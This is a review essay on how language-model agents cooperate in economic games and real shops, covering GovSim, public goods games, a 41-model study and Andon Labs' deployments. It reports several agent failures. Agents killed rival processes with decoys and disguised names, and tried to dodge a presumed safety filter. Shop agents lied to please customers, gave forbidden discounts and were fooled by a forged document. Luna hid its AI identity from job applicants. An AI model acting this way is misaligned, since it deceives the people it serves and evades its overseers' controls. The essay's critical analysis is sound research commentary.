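A common-pool resource is a stock that many people can draw on and that shrinks as they use it, such as fish or grazing land. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share such a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A full run lasts 12 months.

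The agents can catch half the stock each month without shrinking it, so five agents with a full lake can take 10 tons each. Taking slightly more empties the lake within three months.

| Start of month | Stock if each takes 10 tons | Stock if each takes 12 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 |

Agents that each take 10 tons of fish a month catch 120 tons each over the year. If each tries to take 12 tons a month instead, each gets 12, 12 and 8 tons in the first three months, a total of 32, and then there are no fish left.

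The lake is a social dilemma because one agent can still gain by overfishing at the others' expense. If a single agent takes 12 tons and the others take 10, the next month starts with 96 tons, and the group must catch 4 tons less than usual to refill the lake. If they split that reduction equally, each agent catches 0.8 tons less. The greedy agent gains 1.2 tons overall, while the other four lose 3.2 tons between them.

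Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each one five times with the lake, five with a shared pasture and five with a polluted river. GPT-4o made the resource last the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most of the other models never did, and groups of Llama 3 70B agents used up the resource in the first month of every run.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of these failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. Groups lasted longer when their model was better at forming beliefs about other agents (a correlation of 0.83), and also when a prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. A GovSim score therefore measures a mixture of restraint and planning skill, and these failures don't necessarily mean that the models were selfish. Even a selfish agent has good reason to protect the lake if it plans ahead,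 and a generous agent may help to empty it by miscalculating how much is safe to take.

Cooperation was also fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 units to 35.

Researchers still use GovSim, usually with the same model for every agent, as in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this deliberately, because a more capable agent might start to lead the others or exploit them. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out another limitation, that the agents have equal rights to the resource. Outside a simulation, users of a shared resource could easily have different models and unequal rights, so GovSim scores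 may be a poor guide to how they would share it.

Scarcity also affects whether agents benefit from making their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents propose and vote on rules for a fishery, and the simulation enforces the rules that pass. When fish were plentiful, self-made rules raised the chance that all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five.

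### Reasoning models in a public goods game

In a public goods game, players add to a common fund instead of taking from one. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Players started each round with 20 tokens of play money. The game multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally.

In every round, players also choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. In the group with sanctions, a player can spend one token to give another player one token or take three away from them. Players have 20 extra tokens for this and keep whatever they don't spend. If nobody uses sanctions, each player ends the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes.

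If six players contributed fully and a seventh held out, the holdout would get about 67 tokens and the others 47 each. But if each of the six spent one token on punishment, the holdout would lose 18 tokens and end with 49, less than it would have earned by contributing. Punishment can therefore sustain cooperation, although each player would prefer that someone else did the punishing.

The free-rider column in the table below shows how often players gave 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

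| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

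Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models often fail to cooperate. In explaining one choice, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". The prompt had not given the players a goal, so the model supplied this one itself. An agent acting on someone's behalf usually receives a goal and might behave differently.

The evidence that reasoning itself causes free-riding is weaker, because the reasoning models also differ from the others in many other ways. In the o3-mini tests, where only the effort setting changed, average contributions rose with more reasoning, although free-riding was also most common at the highest setting. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

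High contributions also didn't guarantee high earnings. Each token contributed creates 0.6 tokens for the group, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. With o3-mini at high effort, players contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Ranking models by contributions would put GPT-4o-mini ahead of GPT-4o, even though it earned almost 7 tokens less per round, again because of punishment.

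Models also rank differently on cooperation in GovSim and the public goods game. GPT-4o did best in GovSim but gave the least of the four ordinary models in the public goods game. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the opposite, though the two studies used different versions of it. A result from one game may not carry over to another, let alone to a workplace, which is a good reason to test each model in several games.

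### Six games for 41 models

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on six games. The models come from 12 families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. In each game, ten copies of a model play in two groups of five. The researchers ran each game 50 times per model and calculated the model's average score for that game. The six averages form the model's cooperative profile.

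| Game | Score | Selfish or cautious choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Effort | 0 | 10 |
| Common-pool resource | Tokens taken | 10 | 0 |
| Common-pool resource with sanctions | Tokens taken | 10 | 0 |
| Collective Risk | Tokens given per round | 0 | About 1 |
| O-Ring | Tokens withdrawn | 0 | 6 |
| Public goods | Tokens given to one's own group | 0 | 10 |

In the common-pool game, ten players share 100 tokens, and each can take up to 10. The game triples what is left and divides it equally among them. If nobody takes anything, each gets 30 tokens, and if everyone takes 10, each gets only 10. A player who takes 10 while the others take nothing gets 37.

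Weakest-Link measures something closer to trust, because the hard part is being confident that everyone else will make the effort. A player earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. If ten players all choose 10, they earn 10 each, and nobody can gain by choosing less. But if one chooses 0, the other nine lose 10 each.

In Collective Risk, the players must give a total of 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings. Kumar and colleagues put the fair share at about 1.25 tokens per round, which would be right for eight players, but with ten players it is 1. Some prompts in their appendix also mention eight players or a group of eight, although the design has ten players in groups of five. If the models received those prompts, they were misinformed about how many players would share the money.

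The O-Ring game, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, has an unusual score. Players withdraw tokens from a shared pool to improve the quality of their own work, and pay for each token they withdraw. A team's output is

1000 × (share of the pool remaining) × (the five members' qualities multiplied together)

where a member's quality is its withdrawal divided by 10. Every player gets 20 tokens if both teams produce at least 50. If all ten players withdraw 6, each team produces about 54, and each player earns 20 − 6 = 14. If they all withdraw 5, output falls to 23 and nobody gets the reward. If they all withdraw 10, they succeed but earn only 10 each. A withdrawal is therefore an investment in the team up to a point, and a waste after it.

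Larger models generally played closer to the best outcome for everyone. Some of the smallest chose numbers close to 10 whatever the game. This looked like perfect cooperation in Weakest-Link, where they made nearly the maximum effort, like greed in the common-pool game, where they took nearly the maximum, and like pointless generosity in Collective Risk, where they gave about 9 tokens per round.

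### Research teams on a shared budget

For the team task, Kumar and colleagues gave each model a dataset and had it produce a scientific report. The datasets were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. One dataset, for example, contained a sudden shift in animal populations for the agents to detect, and another contained faults in industrial sensors. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence: one prepared the data, one built a model, one evaluated it and one wrote the report. All the agents in a run used the same language model. They could run code, read other teams' files, send messages and ask another team to redo its work.

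The teams shared one budget of $0.50 to $10. Every thousand tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) cost $0.0005 to read and $0.003 to write. When 30% of the money was left, the agents received a warning to finish concisely, and at 15% they had to stop and submit what they had. In some runs the agents could see the whole budget, in others only their own team's spending, and in others neither.

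Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged the reports on three outcomes, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Accuracy: whether the report found the true patterns in the data.
- Quality: whether it used sound methods and gave specific numerical results.
- Completeness: how many of seven required sections had real content.

A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, mostly agreed with the first on quality and completeness (correlations of 0.88 and 0.83) but less on accuracy (0.59). The study covers 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, with about five runs of each.

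The budget probably didn't constrain most teams much. A typical model read about 131,000 text tokens and wrote about 30,000 per run, which costs 131 × $0.0005 + 30 × $0.003, or roughly $0.15. The smallest budget was more than three times that, and only two of the 41 models would have exceeded it at their average use. In the regression, too, neither the size of the budget nor hiding it had a clear effect on any outcome.

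The agents also had no private reason to overspend. They were all working on the same report, and an agent that spent credits on extra analysis kept nothing for itself, whereas a fisher keeps the catch. The fishermen whose public goods choices matched their daily work faced much the same dilemma in the game as at work. These research teams needed coordination and skill, but their members faced hardly any conflict between selfish and shared interests.

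### How the regression links games to reports

Kumar and colleagues used a regression with two levels, which they estimated together. The first level treats a model's average in a game as a noisy measurement of how it really tends to play:

observed game score = true game score + sampling noise

The second level relates the six true scores to the reports:

outcome = constant + β₁ × (true score in game 1) + … + β₆ × (true score in game 6) + capability controls + task conditions + error

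The capability controls are three benchmark scores (instruction following, general knowledge and mathematics), the model's size, and whether it is a thinking variant, which reasons at length before answering. The task conditions include the dataset, the budget and the team size. Each β is the change in the outcome when a game score rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the equation stays the same.

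| Game score | More cooperative if | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | Higher | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Public goods giving | Higher | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Common-pool extraction | Lower | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common-pool extraction with sanctions | Lower | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | Closer to 6 | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

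Only the +0.043 effect has a 95% interval that includes zero. The effects on accuracy are small, but some of the other effects are large. The 0.268 drop in completeness amounts to nearly two of the seven sections.

### Whether cooperative models wrote better reports

Excluding O-Ring, the table has 12 coefficients that can test whether cooperative models simply make better teammates. If they do, the coefficients for effort and giving should be positive and those for extraction negative. Four of the 12 have the expected sign, seven have the opposite sign, and one could be either. Other things being equal, models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in Weakest-Link wrote slightly more accurate reports but finished fewer sections.

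O-Ring withdrawal is the only score in the table with the same sign for all three outcomes, but its meaning is unclear. Kumar and colleagues say that models with high withdrawals "withdraw from joint processes". But in the game, a player who withdraws nothing contributes nothing and reduces its team's output to zero. If most models withdrew more than 6, the negative sign could mean that wasteful players also made poor teammates. If most withdrew less than 6, it would mean that players who invested more in the team wrote worse reports. The abstract says that models that invest in team production do better, but the printed coefficients fit that claim only if investing means withdrawing less.

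The two common-pool scores have the largest coefficients for quality, +0.651 and −0.520, but these make sense only when read together. Taken alone, +0.651 would mean that two models two standard deviations apart in extraction differ by 1.3 points in quality, which is more than the full 1-point scale. A model that takes a lot without sanctions probably also takes a lot with them, and if both scores rise by one standard deviation, predicted quality rises by only 0.651 − 0.520 = 0.131.

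Statisticians call this problem collinearity. When two predictors rise and fall together, a regression can estimate their combined effect fairly well but their separate effects poorly, and one may get a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one. A check by Kumar and colleagues supports this explanation. They first estimated the game scores without using the report results, then ran the second regression. The quality coefficients shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, but their sum, +0.157, was close to the original.

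Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast between the two common-pool games differently, as a sign that responsiveness to sanctions helps a team. That could partly explain the results for quality. But among models that took the same amount without sanctions, those that took more despite the threat of sanctions wrote more accurate and more complete reports, the opposite of what we would expect if responsiveness helped.

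### How far to trust the coefficients

The study has thousands of observations but only 41 models. A model's game scores are the same in every run, so more runs of the same model add little information about how game scores relate to reports. The regression has 11 predictors that vary only between models (six game scores and five capability controls), which leaves fewer than four models per predictor.

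The intervals may also be too narrow. If one model writes unusually good reports for a reason that none of the predictors captures, all its reports will be better than predicted. The regression should then count them as one piece of evidence instead of about 85, the average number of observations per model. Researchers usually handle this by giving each model its own error term. Kumar and colleagues did so when they analysed play in the games, but neither the printed equation for the team task nor the full table of results in the appendix includes such a term.

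A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a tenth of the unexplained variation came from lasting differences between models, the true standard errors would be larger by a factor of about

√(1 + 84 × 0.1) ≈ 3.1

The tenth is invented, but it is not extreme. The interval for Weakest-Link effort and accuracy would widen from [0.008, 0.030] to about [−0.015, 0.053], so the effect could be zero. The interval for O-Ring withdrawal and completeness would be about [−0.30, −0.16], which would still exclude zero.

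Kumar and colleagues controlled for capability because a generally better model might do well in both the games and the team task. They also corrected for noise in the game scores, which would otherwise make the links with the outcomes look weaker. They describe the results as a predictive association, not proof that a cooperative disposition causes good teamwork. These precautions are sensible, but the game scores were already quite precise, so correcting for noise does not make up for the small number of models.

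Most coefficients kept their signs in the researchers' two-stage check. But the link between Weakest-Link effort and incomplete reports weakened from −0.096 to −0.022, with an interval that included zero. So the finding that cooperative models wrote more accurate but less complete reports may depend on how the researchers fitted the regression.

The abstract's claim that cooperative profiles "robustly predict" performance is too strong. The regression accounts for about 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness, but these figures include the effects of the benchmarks and tasks, and they measure only how well the regression fits the models used to build it. Kumar and colleagues did not test it on other models. They could do so by repeating the analysis 12 times, leaving out one model family each time and predicting its results from the others. They could also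 check whether the games improve on predictions based on the benchmarks alone.

Such a test could still favour the games. A screening tool doesn't need intuitive signs, as long as it works on new models. But screening may save little time for someone interested in only one task. One sweep of the six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a team task, but a reliable profile needs about 20 sweeps, which take about as long as running the team task three times. The games would save more time if one profile could predict performance in many tasks.

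### What prompting and thinking changed

The study also includes a simpler test, which compares the same model with and without theory-of-mind prompting. This prompting asks agents to consider what others know and intend. In the games, it moved play 3.5% of the way from the selfish outcome to the best outcome for everyone. In the team task, it raised completeness by 0.023, or about a sixth of one section, and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

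When Kumar and colleagues compared otherwise identical conditions with and without the prompt, they also found no significant change in how files passed between teams. The direction therefore matched for one of the three outcomes. This comparison doesn't depend on differences between 41 models, so it is more trustworthy than the link between profiles and reports. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may be able to reason about others in a simple game but fail to use that ability in a complicated task.

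Thinking variants were not clearly more selfish in the games, although the public goods results for o1-mini suggested they would be. Several of the 41 models come in thinking and ordinary versions of the same size, and comparing these is fairer than comparing o1-mini with Llama. On a scale where 1 is fully selfish play, thinking variants were 0.021 further from the best outcome, with an interval from −0.067 to +0.110, so a moderate increase in selfishness is still possible.

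In a regression that held game scores and all other predictors constant, thinking variants scored 0.016 lower for accuracy and 0.037 lower for completeness in the team task. Their play in the games therefore doesn't explain these differences.

### Agents that shut down others on the same computer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an accidental conflict over shared resources among Mythos 5 agents that were supposed to solve maths problems independently. Because of a fault in the setup, some of them started in the same directory, sharing files and a limit on how often they could call the model. Many of the agents then shut down others' processes and tried to protect their own. They disguised the names of processes, launched decoys and wrote scripts that killed duplicates in the background.

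Anthropic found only one such incident in its monitoring of internal use and calls the behaviour very rare. But agents may rarely share a directory by accident, so one incident is weak evidence of how often they would fight if they did, although fighting was common in this case.

This was closer to a social dilemma than the science task was, because each agent had its own work to finish and could gain from having fewer competitors for the shared limit. None of the six games would have predicted the form it took, because their players can take tokens, withhold them or pay to punish someone, but can't remove another player. Mythos 5 was also not among the 41 open-weight models, so there is no paired comparison.

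The agents may not have meant to compete. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was killing their processes because of particular words in their reasoning, so they tried to avoid those words. An agent that finds an unexpected copy of its own program may also mistake it for a leftover from an earlier attempt and delete it. In a game, every player knows from the rules that others are present and what those others want. Anthropic could rerun the maths problems with a note that other agents are using the directory. If the agents then left one another alone, the original conflict probably came from confusion. If they kept killing processes they knew belonged to others, a low cooperation score would be a more plausible warning sign.

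## Agents left running for weeks: real shops and agent communities

The research teams that Kumar and colleagues tested typically finished in about ten minutes, and their instructions laid out most of the work. An agent that runs a shop operates for weeks or months, and its customers can ask it for anything. Andon Labs, which built the Vending-Bench simulations, has also put agents in charge of real shops, first with Anthropic and later without it.

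| Setting | Agents | Length | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | One, on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month | Restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler |
| Project Vend, phase two | Three, on Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 | Several months | Delivered goods, checked purchases, undid bad decisions |
| Seven office machines | One or more per location, on six models in all | Up to August 2025 | Placed orders and intervened regularly |
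| Andon Market, a store | A lead agent with helpers, on Claude | Since April 2026 | Employed the staff and reviewed a dismissal |

These trials can test whether models that are generous in games will also be generous with a shop's money, and whether a model's results in a simulated business predict how it will run a real one.

### What the first shop agent controlled

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. It talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over Slack. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

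The customers and goods were real, but Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and it started a pre-order service when a customer suggested one, but the shop lost money over the month. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a while, it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes to sell for less than they had cost.

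### Discounts and the dictator game

Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing codes, but it was offering them again within days.

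A discount like this costs more than it seems to. If an item costs the shop c and sells for p, a discount of share s keeps total profit the same only if sales grow by a factor of

(p − c) / ((1 − s) × p − c)

A bag of chips that costs the shop $1 and sells for $2 makes $1 of profit. With 25% off, it makes 50 cents, so the shop has to sell twice as many bags to earn the same profit. If the chips cost the shop $1.50, the discount removes all the profit, and no increase in sales can make up for it.

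Claudius, the Claude agent that ran Anthropic's shop, gave discounts that resemble giving in the dictator game, where GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did. A discount is also a gift when the customer would have paid full price. But those dictator game results don't cover Claude, so no model here was measured in both settings.

The dictator game also differs from Claudius's shop in ways that could matter. The recipient in the game usually says nothing, while Claudius's customers argued with it for weeks, so a model that is stingy in the game could still give in to a persistent customer. Claudius was also giving away its employer's money after being explicitly told to make a profit. A model that is generous with its own points in the game could be stricter with an employer's money.

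Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That would explain the discounts, but not why Claude did not accept a customer's $100 offer for Irn-Bru. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made the shop up to $85, so generosity seems to have been only part of the problem.

A dictator game that more closely resembles the shop might show whether models give discounts out of generosity or compliance. Wang and Navarro-Martinez made the game better at predicting people's behavior by making it more realistic. A version for models could state who owns the money and let the recipient ask repeatedly for more. If a model gave little until the recipient asked, compliance would look like the better explanation for the discounts.

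Only part of the losses became gains for someone else. Suppose the shop pays $40 for a cube and sells it for $15 to a customer who values it at $20. The customer gains $5 and the shop loses $25, so the sale destroys $20 of value. Consumer welfare still rises because it leaves out the owner's loss, which makes it a poor measure of success for a shop that sells below cost.

### A manager with the same weaknesses

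For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models and, at the same time, gave it customer records, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

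Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and was supposed to stop the needless discounts. After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It turned down over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

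Anthropic reports how the numbers of these concessions changed, but not what they cost. In the invented example below, the numbers change as reported, but the concessions cost the shop more in total than before.

| Concession | Cost of each | Before the manager | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $2 | 100 ($200) | 20 ($40) |
| Free items | $5 | 10 ($50) | 5 ($25) |
| Refunds | $15 | 10 ($150) | 30 ($450) |
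| Store credits | $15 | 10 ($150) | 20 ($300) |
| Total | | $550 | $815 |

With smaller refunds, the total would have fallen. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite the manager. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. For example, neither agent realized that a contract to fix the price of onions in January was illegal in the United States until an employee told them.

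Anthropic gives more credit to a routine change in procedure, which required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. The quoted prices were higher and the waits longer, but both were more realistic. Better prompts helped Claudius resist requests for discounts, but employees had also grown tired of asking, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer requests.

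No second shop kept the old setup, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. We don't know whether a managing agent helps, or whether Sonnet 4.5 would have done well with Sonnet 3.7's tools. The two phases do show that an agent can get through most weeks of running a small shop without losing money.

The shop also did much worse when its customers were new to the experiment. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both setups in their newsroom. Futurism reports that a shop agent and a managing agent there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. At one point the reporters used a forged board document to get the managing agent to accept that everything should be free. An agent that trusts any official-looking message can lose money however it would divide a sum in a dictator game.

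### Seven machines and customers who pushed their luck

Other models also gave too much away. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users. Total sales were just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from Andon Labs. All of them were very accommodating, and they often gave discounts that their instructions explicitly forbade.

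In the most expensive case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1. When a customer asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer ordered 1,000 of these, so he owed $1,000 for $50,000 of credit. The agent let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit, which left him $49,000 to spend in the shop without having paid anything.

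The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned the happy hour's finances, it calculated that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance. The shop cancelled the orders, so the $49,000 loss was only on paper. A person would have had to approve any large purchase anyway.

During the happy hour, the agent scored each customer for trust and business value in every message because a customer had asked it to. Andon Labs thinks it paid far more attention to these scores than to profit. These customers could give the agent a new goal mid-conversation, whereas the payoffs in a stylized game stay as the researcher wrote them. Reminding an agent that it was supposed to make a profit often got it to pursue profit again.

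The agents also lied to please people. GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and kept adding technical details as an Andon Labs founder questioned it. A small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, invented a four-person pricing team and named each member. In nearly every deception that Andon Labs found, the agent made up something that a customer wanted to hear.

That is almost the reverse of what happened in the simulated Vending-Bench Arena, where models lied to suppliers and refused refunds to increase their profits. The difference could be due to the models, since most of those in the Arena came out later and may have had more training in pursuing goals. It could also be due to the customers, since real people in an office can flatter an agent, complain about it to colleagues and come back the next day with a new trick. To separate the two explanations, we would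 need to test one of the harsher models on an office machine, or an older one in the Arena.

The trial doesn't show how often people would normally exploit such a shop, because the machines stood in offices full of people who enjoyed fooling them. Andon Labs saw several attempts a day at each location. It welcomed them as a safety test but acknowledges that they make the trial less realistic. A shop with ordinary customers would probably lose less, though fewer people might be willing to report a mistake.

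### A store with rent and employees

Andon Labs opened a full-size store, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff after interviewing them by phone.

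Later that month, the store had lost $13,000, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it still had not made a profit by August, and that Andon Labs never expected it to. Rent alone is about $250 a day, compared with $2 a day for a simulated vending machine. If the store made $10 on each sale, it would need 25 sales a day to cover rent before paying anyone. A human manager might also have lost money there, but there is no comparable human-managed store to check against.

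Some of Luna's mistakes were clearly its own. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare ones on sale. It also forgot to schedule staff, which closed the store for three days. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that another agent ordered 120 eggs for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, although the kitchen had no stove. An agent can make this kind of mistake no matter how willing it is to cooperate.

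The best-documented decision is the dismissal of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. It gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract because it had lost track of the handbook. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

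GPT-4 never forgave a defection in repeated games, so we would not have expected Luna to be this patient. Luna's patience may be due more to gaps in its memory than to a willingness to forgive. Researchers usually put every earlier move of a repeated game into the prompt, so the model has no chance to forget one. Luna had to find its own records, and it could hardly enforce a rule that it no longer remembered making.

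Andon Labs replayed the case with other models. The most advanced models reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. Of these trials, this is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the models all judged the same employee. But the replay tests only one decision, and it can't show whether a stronger model would have remembered the handbook in the first place.

People also steered the store more than its description as an AI-run business suggests. *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna wrote for Andon Market's website, describes the agent as making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consulting a "Board" when it gets stuck. A co-founder said it had full autonomy apart from signing the lease. Yet The Next Web found that every important decision so far had followed a prompt from a person. Both descriptions may be right if Luna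 handles routine orders alone and people step in when something important goes wrong.

Luna also did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that mentioning this in an advertisement might put off good candidates. This choice served the store at the applicants' expense, so Luna did not always act like an agent that only tries to be nice.

### How well the simulation predicted the shops

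Andon Labs built the original Vending-Bench before Project Vend began, so the first shop was a fair test of the simulation. The simulation had correctly suggested that a run could go badly off course. Claudius imagined a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered that day. One breakdown in one month is far too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

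The simulation was less useful for predicting the shop's main weakness, because simulated customers buy things but don't spend weeks persuading the seller to lower its prices. Andon Labs made suppliers and customers more difficult in Vending-Bench 2, partly because of what had happened in its real deployments. The simulation is now more realistic, but its agreement with the earlier shops is no longer evidence that it can predict what happens in real ones.

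Newer models did better in both the benchmark and the real shop. Sonnet 4.5 ranked second to Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Vending-Bench 2 when Gemini joined the ranking, and it was one of the models running Anthropic's shop as its losses shrank. This is the closest thing to a paired comparison, but the shop's results can't confirm the ranking because Gemini 3 Pro did not run the shop, and Sonnet 4.5 had new tools, a set procedure and a lot of human help.

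Futurism describes the later Claude Opus 4.6 as a major improvement on the newsroom's agents because it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Vending-Bench 2. But that compares a new model in a simulation with an older one in a real office full of reporters. Opus 4.6 may well have resisted the reporters better, but its balance in a simulation isn't evidence of that.

Opus 4.8 could provide a closer match. The Star reports that it is the model behind Luna, while The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs may have switched between them, since Opus 4.8 first appeared in the Arena in May, after the store had opened. If Opus 4.8 was managing the store that summer, the lost handbook fits the memory problems that Andon Labs suspected in the simulation. But Opus 4.8 threatened its rivals in the Arena, while Luna let a store employee be late 17 times. The same model can be tough on competitors and lenient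 with staff, and the single-player simulation includes no competitors or staff.

Simulated balances are also poor forecasts of real income. GPT-6 Astra's record of about $15,515 for one simulated machine roughly equals the total sales, before costs, of all seven office machines by August 2025. The models and lengths of time differ, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the simulation exaggerates. Even the best model earned far less than the simulation allows. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 a year there, four times Astra's result.

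### Agents that talk to each other for months

Repeated games suggest that agents that work together for months should form stable partnerships, because each can punish the other later. In one of Andon Labs' deployments, two agents ran daily operations and a third managed them. Over several months, Andon Labs never saw an operations agent try to overrule or get around the manager.

This was stable, but it's weak evidence for reciprocity. The agents worked for the same business and had no private earnings, so none could gain by cheating the others. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' later shops and cafés also have a lead agent that directs others, with separate agents for purchasing, customers and logistics. To test reciprocity, Andon Labs could give the agents separate budgets and let each keep what it saves.

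Agreement between agents also caused problems. Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes chatted all night, exchanging ever grander congratulations about "eternal transcendence". These chats would score well on most measures of cooperation, since each agent supported everything the other said, but they did nothing for the shop, and Anthropic eventually stopped them with firmer prompts. In another case, customers were asking for refunds while the Andon Labs staff who handled refunds did not answer. Within about half an hour, a managing agent was calling the delay a nuclear catastrophe and filling its records with useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs found that such language grew as agents talked to themselves and one another, sometimes until they stopped using their tools properly.

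It is also hard to decide what to count in larger communities of agents. In the AI Village, several models share a group chat and work for weeks on goals that the organisers choose. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, but people set up those agents and can tell them what to post. In simulated towns, researchers write the characters' personalities and decide what the characters can do to one another. A friendly exchange in any of these communities may reflect what an owner, an organiser or a researcher asked for. The agents also give up nothing by being friendly, whereas a player in a dictator game has to give up points to be kind. To compare such a community with a game, researchers would need a record of what people had told each agent to do, and situations where helping another agent uses up something the helper needs, such as money, time or access to a computer.

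## Why game scores and market outcomes come apart

Knowing an agent's instructions would let us explain only part of its behaviour. The trading rules, the language of the prompt and the number of messages an agent sends can also differ between a game and a market. Researchers have deliberately changed some of these and measured the effect, but for others we have only a plausible explanation.

### Earning money and finishing first

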